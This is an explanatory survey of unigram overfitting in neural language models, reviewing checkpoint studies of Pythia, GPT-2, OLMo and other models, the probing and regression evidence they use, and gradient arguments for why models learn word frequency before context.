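# Unigram overfitting and the suppression of context in small language models during training

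## Word frequency, context and hidden states

Unigram overfitting is the tendency of a neural language model, early in training, to make predictions that follow overall word frequency more closely than the preceding text warrants. The model gives high probability to "the", "of" and the comma in any sentence, because these are common everywhere. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) first demonstrated the unigram stage, the part of training when predictions are closest to raw word frequencies. Context suppression is the related but separate idea that earlier words may lose some of their effect during training, either on the model's predictions or on its hidden states, the vectors that store what it has computed about the text.

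A language model that predicts from word frequency alone may hold no information about the preceding text in its hidden states, or it may hold a good deal and not use it. Much of the subject's difficulty lies in this distinction, and anyone who reads hidden states to learn how a network represents language needs to know which case applies. This matters most for small language models, of roughly ten million to a few hundred million parameters, and for larger models early in training, because researchers often study both in place of finished systems that take more compute to train.

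### From token to logit

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the usual setting, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call left-to-right, causal or autoregressive in *Speech and Language Processing*, the model takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 for that token gives a loss of 0.693 nats, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.105. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over a batch of text.

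Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how a transformer processes a token. The model first looks up the token's embedding, a learned vector. Each layer then adds the outputs of its attention block and its feed-forward network (also called an MLP) to this vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given position and layer is the hidden state.

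In each transformer layer, the feed-forward network works on each position independently, while attention heads read the current position and all preceding ones, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes. Information from earlier tokens can therefore reach a position only through attention. The current token's embedding is already there, so a transformer whose attention did nothing could still learn which tokens tend to follow which.

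At the end of the stack, the readout turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. The readout (or unembedding matrix) has one row per token, and the score, called a logit, is the dot product of the hidden state *h* with the token's row *w*:

logit(v) = h · w(v)

A softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one. The model outputs word frequencies when each logit equals the logarithm of that token's frequency plus a constant shared by all tokens.

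Training changes the hidden states and the readout together. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write the change in a logit between two checkpoints (copies of the weights that the trainers save along the way) as

Δlogit(v) = Δh · w(v) + h · Δw(v) + Δh · Δw(v)

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing at once. The logits alone are not enough to separate these terms, so when a prediction starts to depend on context, the cause may be new information in the hidden state or a readout that has learned to use information that was already there.

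### Frequencies, bigrams and the true distribution

In a unigram distribution, each token's probability is its share of the training text, regardless of what precedes it. If "the" makes up 5% of the tokens, its unigram probability is 0.05 after every context. A bigram probability depends on the one preceding token. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a toy example in which "models" has probability 0.4 after "language", whether or not "large" came earlier. In general, an n-gram probability depends on the preceding n−1 tokens, and researchers estimate it by counting.

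The true conditional distribution depends on all the preceding text. It can't be estimated by counting, because most long stretches of text occur only once. Counts are already sparse for five-word sequences, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) uses shorter sequences when a longer one is missing from the corpus.

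The usual measure of how far one distribution *q* lies from another, *p*, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln [ p(v) / q(v) ]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they agree, and its value generally depends on their order. A model's average loss equals the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true conditional distribution, plus the average KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's.

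For example, suppose the contexts "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" are equally common, and only "is" or "are" ever follows them. The next token is "is" with probability 0.9 in the first context and "are" with probability 0.9 in the second. Across both contexts, each verb has a unigram probability of 0.5.

- A predictor that ignores context gives 0.5 to each verb and loses ln 2 = 0.693 nats per token.
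- A predictor that uses context gives 0.9 and 0.1 and loses −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats.
- The difference is 0.368 nats, which is exactly the KL divergence from the true distribution to the unigram one: 0.9 ln (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.5).

A bigram predictor does no better here than the unigram one, because both contexts end in "cabinet" and the word that determines the verb comes earlier. If the contexts ended at "key" and "keys", the bigram predictor would reach 0.325.

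An untrained model starts with a much higher loss. Pythia-160M, a small model common in this research, has 50,304 rows in its readout, and spreading probability evenly over that many tokens gives a loss of 10.83 nats. In the example, learning that only two tokens ever occur and that they are equally frequent would save 10.13 nats, and learning to use the context would save a further 0.37. Real text leaves far more to gain from context, but the three levels of loss keep the same order, with chance the highest, then frequency, then context.

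### What "overfitting" means here

Chang and Bergen measured the KL divergence between the unigram distribution and their models' predictions on held-out text. The divergence fell, then rose again as the predictions came to reflect other information, and they wrote that the models "overfitted to raw token frequencies early in training." This unigram overfitting differs from what overfitting means in most of machine learning, which is that a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones.

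The argument depends on the rise, because any model that learns to predict text will move towards the unigram distribution at first. Good predictions share information with word frequencies, unlike an even spread over the vocabulary. In the example above, the correct predictor lies 0.511 nats from the unigram distribution (taking the unigram distribution as *p*, as Chang and Bergen did). A model that blended steadily from an even spread into the correct predictor would fall towards 0.511 and stop there. If a model falls well below 0.511 and then rises back, its predictions were for a time closer to the unigram distribution than the correct ones are.

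Unigram overfitting doesn't require the model to see any text twice. Word frequencies are much the same from one batch to the next, so a predictor that relies on them makes the same errors on old and new text. In the example, it loses 0.693 nats on both. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that the standard Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 334 billion, less than one full pass, so memorised passages cannot explain a unigram stage in them. Michaelov and colleagues also use the word "overfitting" for n-grams, and they tested their models on sentences they had checked were absent from the training data. In the field's usual terminology, a model in the unigram stage underfits, because it has not yet learned most of what it could from the training text. The established name is slightly unfortunate, but it does convey that the model's predictions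 match word frequencies too closely.

### Four claims about missing context

Statements that a young model "ignores context" can mean at least four things.

1. Its predictions ignore everything before them, the current token included. This is unigram prediction in the strict sense.
2. Its predictions use only the current token, as a bigram predictor's do.
3. Its hidden states do not vary with context.
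4. Its hidden states vary with context, but the readout does not use the variation.

A model's predictions can ignore context either because the readout does not use it or because the hidden state does not record it. Suppose the last hidden state has two coordinates and equals (1, 1) after "The keys to the cabinet" and (1, −1) after "The key to the cabinet". Let the readout row for "are" be (0, a) and the row for "is" be (0, −a). With a = 0, both verbs get probability 0.5 in both contexts and the loss is 0.693, although the second coordinate records whether the subject is singular or plural. With a = 1.099, the same hidden states yield probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.325. If the hidden state is instead (1, 0) in both contexts, every readout gives the same probabilities in both, and the loss cannot fall below 0.693.

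Constant hidden states guarantee constant predictions, but hidden states can also vary while predictions stay constant. Measuring outputs therefore can't show whether the hidden states lack context or contain context that the model doesn't use. In a bigram-like model, the hidden states vary from position to position simply because the current token does, so a fair test for context keeps the current token fixed and changes what came earlier, as the cabinet sentences do.

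An untrained transformer's hidden states already differ a little between contexts, because attention heads with random weights still copy some information from the positions they read. If the hidden states hardly vary with context at some later step, training has removed that variation or made it small relative to the rest of the hidden state, which would be context suppression in the hidden states. Context suppression in the predictions would be a fall in how much earlier tokens affect the output.

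Researchers often use two tools to examine hidden states directly. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether the subject is plural, from the hidden states.

The tools can disagree. Replace the hidden states of the example with (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0.98, which looks like near-total collapse, yet a probe that checks the sign of the second coordinate is right every time. The readout with a = 1.099 still gives 0.9 as well. High similarity shows that a large shared component is present, and it leaves open whether a small component carries the context. (Some training experiments report representation collapse, in which the hidden states of different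 positions become nearly parallel, and the same caution applies to them.)

Probes have the opposite weakness and can find too much. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) warn in *PolyPythias* that a probe fitted only for accuracy can learn to map even random representations to the right labels, so they add a penalty that favours simple probes. To see how much of a probe's success owes nothing to training, He and colleagues run the same probe on the untrained model and on the prompt's tokens alone. They call information "available" if a linear probe can decode it from the hidden state, and "expressed" if the model's own readout scores the right answer higher. Because the readout is also linear, a different readout could in principle have used what a linear probe finds in the last hidden state to choose between two tokens.

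### The public checkpoint suites

A unigram stage cannot be seen in a finished model. Researchers could observe it because a few groups published copies of their models saved during training, which most developers do not do.

Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, then trained each again on a copy of the corpus without near-duplicates. For every model they released 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling up to 512, and every thousandth step to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 512 falls after roughly 1.1 billion tokens. The doubling schedule is important here because a change within the first few hundred steps would otherwise go unseen, but there are no checkpoints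 between steps 512 and 1,000. Pythia's embedding and readout are separate matrices, so researchers can follow the readout on its own.

The embedding and readout hold an unusually large share of the parameters in the smallest Pythia models. Of the 70 million parameters in the smallest of the original eight, only 19 million lie outside them. He et al. put the readout's share at about 42% in a 31-million-parameter model and about 10% in Pythia-1B. Findings about how the readout behaves in tiny models may therefore not fully carry over to larger ones.

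Results from a single run per size could also be due to chance. PolyPythias adds nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, each with new random initial weights and a new data order, for about 7,000 new checkpoints. These sizes span almost exactly the range of small language models. van der Wal and colleagues found training dynamics highly consistent across the runs, with two outliers, both at 410 million parameters. Michaelov and colleagues' Parc models extend beyond transformers, with six runs each of a Pythia-style transformer, a state-space model (Mamba) and a modern recurrent network (RWKV). Each run lasts 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens, which is as much text as Pythia's first thousand steps, so its 73 checkpoints show early training in detail.

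OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is larger and more recent, and is released with its training data and code as well as its weights. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every intermediate checkpoint they had for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, but these cover the start of training less thoroughly than Pythia's. He and colleagues found no Olmo 3 checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000 of the main pretraining phase, and chose OLMo-2-7B for comparison with Pythia because its checkpoints begin earlier. Ai2 made another set, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, specifically for studying early dynamics. It restarts a one-billion-parameter model from its original random weights and saves it every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. Its first trained checkpoint still comes after about 2.1 billion tokens, the same amount as Pythia's step 1,000, so the set would not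 show a frequency stage that ended sooner.

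## What the predictions of saved checkpoints show

Chang and Bergen found the unigram stage before Pythia existed, in four models they trained themselves. Two of the models process text from left to right: an LSTM (a recurrent network, which takes in text one token at a time) with 37 million parameters, and a GPT-2-style transformer with 108 million. The other two, a BiLSTM with 51 million parameters and a BERT-style transformer with 109 million, use the text on both sides of a missing word to predict it. They trained all four on the same corpus of books and Wikipedia articles, about 852 million tokens in total. They evaluated 208 saved checkpoints of each model, taken every 100 steps for the first thousand steps and then at widening intervals up to step one million.

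### From chance to frequency

Chang and Bergen studied how children and models acquire words, so they began with single words. For each of 611 words that young children commonly learn, they collected up to 512 held-out passages containing the word and measured the model's surprisal at it, which is the loss in bits instead of nats. Before training, every word had a surprisal of about 14.9 bits, the value for a uniform distribution over the 30,004-token vocabulary. The surprisal of many words then moved towards the value that their overall frequency alone would give.

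For a common word this is weak evidence, because almost anything a model learns will raise the word's probability above chance. The LSTM's curve for "lollipop" is better evidence. The word is so rare that a predictor relying on frequency gives it a lower probability than an even guess would, which is one in 30,004. Surprisal at "lollipop" still rose towards the frequency value in passages where "lollipop" was the right answer. A model that was using the surrounding words should have improved there.

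Training can make a prediction worse in this way because it lowers the average loss, not the loss on every word. A word that makes up one in 100,000 tokens has a unigram surprisal of 16.6 bits, which is 1.7 bits worse than chance. A word that makes up 5% of tokens has a unigram surprisal of 4.3 bits, which is 10.6 bits better than chance, and it appears 5,000 times as often. Moving probability from rare words to common ones therefore greatly lowers the average loss.

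The two researchers then compared the models' full predicted distributions with four references: the uniform distribution, the unigram distribution, the bigram distribution and the token that actually occurred. They did this at random positions in 16,000 held-out sequences. All four models moved away from the uniform distribution as their loss fell. Their divergence from the unigram distribution fell and later rose, most markedly in the two LSTMs.

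The rise in KL divergence separates a unigram stage from ordinary improvement, as the cabinet example showed. With the unigram distribution as the reference, the divergence is large when a model gives very little probability to tokens that are common overall. A model that uses context does this constantly, since "the" is almost impossible after "of the", so the divergence rises as the model learns to use context. A low divergence means that the model has not yet begun to rule out common tokens where they don't fit.

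The models' divergence from the bigram distribution was already falling while they approached the unigram distribution. Learning token frequencies was enough to explain this fall, without any use of the preceding token, because the two distributions are similar. They lie 3.86 bits apart on average for the left-to-right models and 5.88 for the models that see context on both sides, and the models' divergence from the bigram distribution during the unigram stage was close to those values. The evidence for a bigram stage came later, when predictions moved away from the unigram distribution, kept approaching the bigram one, and then moved away from that too.

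A recurrent network might favour the preceding token because it reads tokens in order. This explanation doesn't apply to the transformers, whose only information about position came from vectors that started out random. Chang and Bergen concluded that the sequence may come from the task of predicting words rather than the kind of network. Later theory has taken up this idea.

### What frequency gets right in grammar tests

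A model that uses only word frequencies can do well on some tests of grammar. The widely used BLiMP benchmark has 67 tests of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a near-copy with an error. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) ran a unigram model on these tests in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*. The model got every pair right in seven tests, 98.1% right in another, and every pair wrong in eight others.

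The extreme scores come from how the pairs are built. One test pairs subject pronouns such as "she" with reflexives such as "herself", and a model that always prefers "she" gets every pair right. In tests where the rarer word is correct, always preferring the more common word gives the wrong answer every time. These sixteen tests are useful for detecting reliance on frequency, since a model that relied on nothing else would score close to 100% on half of them and 0% on the rest.

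A small four-layer GPT-2 partly matched that pattern. From the start it did well on six of the eight tests that suit the unigram model, but it also did well on four of the eight that the unigram model fails completely. On three of the remaining four, it began at 0% and improved with training. Across all 67 tests, its scores correlated strongly with the unigram model's at first, but the correlation soon dropped. From a certain point on, the model resembled a bigram model more than any other n-gram model.

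Early in training, the model was biased towards frequent words, but its predictions did not depend on frequency alone. Such models nevertheless often generate text that repeats a single word. Choshen and colleagues suggest that frequency determines which token is most probable overall, while much smaller effects of context can determine which of two nearly identical sentences gets the higher probability. If so, context can have almost no effect on a model's strongest predictions but still affect the differences between its weaker ones.

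They also trained two altered versions of the small GPT-2. One averaged over all preceding tokens without regard to order, and the other did the same with only the last five. Early in training, the ordinary model's scores were closer to those of both altered versions than to those of any n-gram model, and later this reversed. The model seems to have used the identity of the preceding words, to some extent, before it used their order. The comparison is coarse because it uses 67 accuracy scores rather than the predictions themselves.

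### One n-gram after another

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 five times on web text and saved 222 checkpoints per run. They recorded each checkpoint's surprisal at one million held-out tokens and correlated it with surprisal from n-gram models. The correlation with the unigram model peaked around step 1,000, after about 33 million tokens of training text. The correlations with the bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram models then peaked in that order.

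At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first", and by step 10,000 most completions were coherent sentences.

The model produces "of the first" just when its predictions are most like the unigram distribution, which is odd because a unigram predictor can't produce a stock phrase so reliably. The most likely explanation is that the two measurements cover different parts of the distribution. Chang and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be chosen, but they computed their correlations over a million tokens, many of which were not the model's top choices. Even at the peak of the unigram stage, the model may already use the preceding token to pick its top choices, while still ranking less likely tokens by frequency.

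The five runs were also most similar almost exactly when they matched the unigram distribution. They became slightly less similar as they approached the 5-gram model, then more similar again as they improved. This suggests that chance had little effect on the frequency stage and somewhat more on later training.

A few tokens showed the opposite pattern from "lollipop". Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were very unlikely given the four tokens before them but seemed to be learned very early. In 89% of these cases, surprisal was lowest within the first 1,000 steps, then rose by more than 2.5 bits and kept fluctuating. The model predicted almost none of them much better than chance at any point. For these tokens, the model's best prediction was a rough guess from frequency, and using context made it worse.

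### Testing models on text without context

Correlations with natural text are limited because frequency and context often favour the same words. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, removed this overlap by generating artificial text. They sampled each token independently from the unigram distribution of Pythia's training corpus, and generated other text from the bigram distribution. They then measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on both kinds of text, for models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

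On the first kind of text, no method does better than predicting by frequency, and a model that relies on earlier words will do worse. Loss on both kinds reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, or about 130 to 540 million tokens into training, and then rose until roughly step 1,000. Loss on unigram text reached its low point first. This is good evidence that the models relied on frequency and then stopped, because the artificial text contained nothing else to learn from and its difficulty never changed.

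After step 1,000 the loss fell again, but this was not a return to the unigram stage. Pythia-12B's early checkpoints did equally well throughout a random sequence, while its later checkpoints did better towards the end than near the start. The later checkpoints appear to use context to infer what kind of text the sequence is. In the smaller models, the loss began to rise again late in training. Belrose and colleagues suspect that these models have too little capacity to keep the simple statistics alongside what they learn later.

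They also tracked the KL divergence between Pythia's predictions and the n-gram distributions. Michaelov and colleagues describe the predictions as moving away from lower-order n-grams and towards higher-order ones, with larger models moving further. Different random seeds gave nearly the same curves. The unigram stage does not appear to be a side effect of warmup, the period at the start of most training runs when the size of the weight updates gradually increases. When Belrose's group retrained the 14- and 70-million-parameter models with a warmup of 14,300 steps, the change had no consistent effect on the shape of the curves.

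### The widest test

Michaelov and colleagues combined these lines of research in a study of 1,418 model instances, each a single model at one checkpoint. Besides the Pythia and Parc models, they used eight GPT-2 runs, with 117 or 345 million parameters, that another group had trained on web pages. They chose one word in each of 77,999 sentences and recorded the log-probability that every instance gave it. They then compared these values with n-gram log-probabilities calculated from each model's training corpus.

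In every model, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. The architecture made little difference. At every step from 80 onwards, the predictions of the Parc transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. The cause of the unigram stage therefore can't be specific to attention.

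The models discussed so far were mostly trained on English, but the pattern is probably not limited to English. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports that, on all three corpora it examined, the surprisals of Chinese language models also drifted away from n-gram statistics after early training.

Unigram and 5-gram probabilities are themselves correlated, so a second analysis asked how much each contributes when the other is held fixed. Michaelov and colleagues fitted a linear regression at each checkpoint:

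model log-probability ≈ a · (unigram log-probability) + b · (5-gram log-probability) + c · (similarity to context) + constant

Standardising every quantity made the three coefficients comparable. At the start of training, *a* rose steeply from near zero, *c* rose with it, and *b* dipped slightly below zero. Then *a* fell while *b* climbed sharply. After that, all three changed slowly.

The regression fitted best when *a* peaked. At that point, three simple quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probabilities, depending on the model. The fit then declined, as one would expect if the predictions came to depend on things that word counts leave out. After the first steps of training, the explained variance never dropped below 50%, even in the largest models.

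Michaelov and colleagues note that the frequency coefficient also decreased, "but not to zero", and conclude that trained models still give frequent words more probability than the 5-gram statistics warrant. This is plausible, but the regression alone doesn't establish it. Many five-word sequences never occur in the corpus, so their probabilities are estimated from shorter sequences and multiplied by 0.4 for each word dropped. Word frequency can then supply information that this crude estimate lacks, so even a perfect predictor might have a positive frequency coefficient. Late predictions remain associated with word frequency, but the regression doesn't show how much of that association is error.

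### Does model size matter?

Larger models also go through the unigram stage. Michaelov and colleagues found it at all ten Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Belrose and colleagues found the matching rise and fall over the same range. How far predictions later move away from word frequencies varies with model size.

By the end of training, the smaller Pythia models correlated with 5-grams about as well as the larger ones, but they kept a higher correlation with unigrams and bigrams. In the regression, their unigram coefficient fell less and their 5-gram coefficient rose less. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found the same trend with different materials, as surprisals from larger Pythia models correlated more weakly with word frequency. Fully trained small models are past the unigram stage, but they remain closer to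 word frequencies than large ones do. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces small models to rely on short-range statistics. This explanation fits the evidence, but they did not test it.

| | Smaller Pythia models | Larger Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram stage | Present | Present, generally earlier |
| Later correlation with unigrams | Falls less | Falls more |
| Final correlation with longer n-grams | Equal or nearly equal | Equal or slightly higher |
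| Variance explained by the regression, late in training | Levels off | Falls further, but stays above 50% |

The effect of size on timing is less clear. Larger Pythia models generally went through the stages earlier, but in the two sizes of GPT-2 the order was reversed. The amount of text a model has trained on does not reliably predict when it reaches a stage either. The models trained on web pages mostly reached each stage in fewer steps than Pythia, although each of their steps covered only a quarter as much text. Chang and colleagues found the unigram peak near step 1,000 in their GPT-2 runs. Pythia's loss on random text was lowest well before that step, but by then Pythia had trained on several times as many tokens. Batch size, learning rate and the choice of measure all differ between these studies, so a step number from one model family should not be assumed to apply to another.

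Late checkpoints can also miss early behaviour in a model with a billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines tasks that compare entities, such as the areas of two states or the birth years of two people. The first public checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B comes too late to show the beginning of training, so the model was retrained from its initial state. On seven of the nine tasks, a frequency heuristic described its answers throughout the first 200 steps. The tasks concern a choice between entities rather than the distribution over next tokens, so this is not the unigram stage itself, but it shows that frequency can dominate early behaviour in a model well above the small range.

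### Similarity to the context

The third quantity in the regression is how similar a word is in meaning to its context. Michaelov and colleagues measured this as the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the average vector of the words before it. They used ready-made vectors from fastText, a tool that gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. After the first 10 to 100 steps, models gave higher probability to words that were similar to their context.

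This is to be expected because coherent text stays on a topic. A sentence about boats is more likely to contain "harbour" than "violin", so a model can lower its loss by learning which words tend to occur together, without learning anything about word order. The result fits Choshen and colleagues' finding that their models, early in training, resembled versions of GPT-2 that ignore word order.

Word frequency could also explain the link between similarity and model predictions. Rare words appear in fewer contexts and tend to get poorer vectors, so their measured similarity to any context may be too low. Common words will then seem to fit their contexts better, and a model that predicts from frequency alone will appear to use meaning. The size of this problem depends on the vectors. With vectors trained on the Common Crawl web corpus, similarity correlated with log-frequency at 0.67 to 0.69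 (nearly half of the variance shared), and its correlation with model predictions peaked at the same time as the unigram correlation. With vectors trained on Wikipedia, similarity correlated with log-frequency at only 0.34 to 0.35 (about an eighth of the variance shared), and its correlation with predictions peaked later, at about the same time as the trigram correlation.

The regression was designed to deal with this. Once it controlled for unigram and 5-gram probabilities, most of the difference between the two sets of vectors disappeared, but a positive effect of similarity remained from early in training onwards. Frequency therefore accounts for much of the raw correlation with the Common Crawl vectors, but probably not for all of the effect. The result is less certain for the first hundred steps, because a linear regression removes only the linear part of a confound, and frequency explains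 so much of the predictions in that period that a small misfit could look like an effect of meaning. If the effect is real, earlier words were already influencing predictions while those predictions were still approaching the unigram distribution.

### Do early habits leave lasting errors?

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) argue that a model that learns simple statistics before better ones can pick up habits that are hard to undo. They trained a 125-million-parameter transformer of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words from BabyLM, a corpus meant to be closer to what a child might encounter, and tracked its performance on the BLiMP tests during training.

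For each test, the researchers compared the model's average surprisal on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the first 30% of checkpoints and in the last 30%. In 34 of the 67 tests, the model favoured the grammatical sentences, giving them lower average surprisal, in both periods. In 9 it favoured the ungrammatical sentences early and the grammatical ones late. In 24 it favoured the ungrammatical sentences in both periods, and in none did it switch from favouring the grammatical sentences to favouring the ungrammatical ones. According to the researchers, these preferences form at around steps 5,000 to 7,000.

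Their explanation, the Bigram Hypothesis, is that the model goes through a stage of predicting from adjacent words and gets stuck wherever those words favour the wrong sentence. One example is the pair "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and "Patrick is about to talk to". The second is ungrammatical, but "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does in a large corpus of American English. Calculated from adjacent pairs alone, the average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a sentence's words are) is 1,351 for the correct sentence and 96 for the wrong one. Only the link between "irritating" and the missing object several words later, at the end of the sentence, favours the correct one.

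Of the 24 tests with lasting errors, Manna and colleagues set aside ten because the sentences were odd or the preference was slight. They judged that bigrams, or in one case trigrams, favored the wrong answer in 12 of the other 14. One of the two exceptions contrasts personal pronouns with reflexives. The model preferred the reflexives, although the personal pronouns were correct and are far more frequent. Among the tests the model got right throughout, Manna and colleagues judged that n-grams favored the right answer in all 30 usable cases.

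The match is suggestive, but it isn't yet a test of the hypothesis. The group made qualitative judgements on tests already sorted by the model's performance, and had not yet built a bigram model from the same corpus to check those judgements. There was only one training run, and its last checkpoint came at step 30,800 of a planned 32,000-step warmup, so the learning rate was still rising. The model also scored below a simple 5-gram model on BLiMP overall. It may just not have had time to correct the errors that remained at the end of such a short run.

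Results from models trained for longer are mixed. The small GPT-2 that Choshen and colleagues studied recovered on three tests where it had started at 0%, so early reliance on frequency doesn't always cause lasting errors. On some other tests it started well and got steadily worse, including a few that a simple n-gram rule solves. The model stopped following that rule before it had learned anything better for those sentences. Early n-gram habits may well slow the learning of some constructions, but showing that they cause permanent errors would take an experiment that changes the early statistics and follows the model to the end of training.

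### What outputs cannot settle

If changing an earlier word changes a prediction while the current token stays the same, the last hidden state must contain some context, because it is the readout's only input. The hidden state can also contain context that doesn't affect predictions, as in the two-coordinate example. So when predictions don't reflect some part of the context, the results in this section can't show whether the hidden state lacks it or the readout doesn't use it.

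Even the best fit between predictions and word counts is compatible with some effect of context. Suppose a model's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats and the regression explains 98% of their variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of about 0.35 nats, enough to raise or lower a typical word's probability by a factor of 1.4. Some of this variation will be noise in the counts, but some could come from the preceding text.

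Chang and colleagues raise the related difficulty that a model can reach the same surprisal at two points in training through different internal mechanisms, one based on frequency and the other on something more subtle. Choshen and colleagues consider only a model's behaviour, and they contrast this approach with probing studies that find linguistic information somewhere in the layers early in training.

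These studies also do not show that training suppresses context, even in the predictions. Testing for suppression would require measuring how much earlier words influence the predictions of the untrained model, then measuring it again during the unigram stage. Predictions can approach the unigram distribution without that influence falling, if it was weak from the start and training adds a strong preference for common tokens.

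## Why frequency is learned before context

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the unigram stage comes mainly from the task of predicting the next token. If so, the explanation can rely only on what transformers and recurrent models share: a hidden state, a linear readout, a softmax and the cross-entropy loss. Two simple calculations with these components explain much of why frequency is learned before context. First, every token of training text provides evidence about word frequency in the same direction, while evidence about context points in a different direction in each context. Second, an untrained model's dependence on context is mostly random, so it raises the loss until training removes it or makes it informative.

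### The push that all contexts share

Let *m* be the average hidden state over all positions in the training text, and let *d* be what remains at a particular position. Then h = m + d, *d* averages to zero, and each logit has two parts:

logit(v) = m · w(v) + d · w(v)

The first part is the same in every context. Only the second can carry information about the preceding text.

After each training example, gradient descent moves a token's readout row along the hidden state. The size of the move is proportional to 1(v) − p(v), where 1(v) is one if the token came next and zero otherwise, and p(v) is the probability the model gave it. Averaged over the text, the move is proportional to

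[f(v) − p̄(v)] m + average of [1(v) − p(v)] d

where f(v) is the token's unigram probability and p̄(v) is the average probability the model gives it.

The first term does not involve context. It moves the rows of tokens the model underpredicts along *m* and the rows of tokens it overpredicts in the opposite direction. The term vanishes only when the model's average prediction matches the token frequencies. If the predictions don't vary with context, this happens when each logit equals the token's log-frequency plus a shared constant.

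In the second term, each contribution points along *d*, which changes from context to context. If the *d* vectors before 1,000 occurrences of "harbour" were unrelated and each as long as *m*, they would add up to a vector about 32 times the length of *m* (the square root of 1,000), while the contributions along *m* would add up to 1,000 times its length.

The cancellation is incomplete because contexts overlap. The hidden state contains the current token's embedding, so part of *d* is the same whenever "of" comes before "the". The signal left after averaging is largely a bigram signal, which fits the finding that models approach the bigram distribution next. Longer sequences recur less often, so more text is needed before their signals stand out.

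The size of *d* matters too. In the cabinet example, the hidden state was (1, 1) after "keys" and (1, −1) after "key", so the first coordinate was the mean and the second was the variation. If a model with a large vocabulary starts by giving every word equal probability, the first push on the row for "are" is about 0.5 along the first coordinate and 0.4 along the second. The model would then learn context almost as quickly as frequency, and would hardly have a unigram stage.

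An untrained network is unlikely to record grammatical number so clearly. If the second coordinate is only 0.1 or −0.1, the push along it falls to 0.04. Computing the logit multiplies this by 0.1 again, so the effect on the prediction is 0.004, which is 125 times smaller than the effect of the mean. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the updates to each weight, and would reduce this gap to about tenfold if the gradients were consistent.

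This argument requires a nonzero mean hidden state, which training can create. On average, the loss pushes hidden states along the sum of [f(v) − p̄(v)] w(v) over all tokens, towards the readout rows of common tokens. Any component that adds the same vector at every position, such as the learned offset in GPT-2's normalisation layers, can learn this shift.

### Published support for the shared push

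*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proved a closely related argument. The optimal constant solution is the best output a network can give while ignoring its input. This is the average target for squared error and the unigram distribution for next-token prediction with cross-entropy.

Their proof concerns deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity between them. In these networks, learning splits into independent components that each link one input pattern to one output pattern. The strength *a* of a component grows from a small initial value *a₀* as

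a(t) = (s/k) / [1 − (1 − s/(k·a₀)) e^(−2st/τ)]

where *s* measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the data, *k* is the strength of the input pattern alone, and τ sets the time scale. The curve is S-shaped, and components with larger *s* rise sooner. Under certain symmetry conditions, the component linking the average input to the average output has the largest *s* in a network with bias terms (learned constants added to a layer's output). The network therefore learns the constant solution first.

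Rubruck and colleagues found that image networks without bias terms still moved towards the constant solution when trained on ordinary handwritten digits, which share many features. The effect disappeared when they placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped. This supports the idea that a shared input component causes the early stage. The researchers did not test language models, whose loss and architecture differ from those in the proof.

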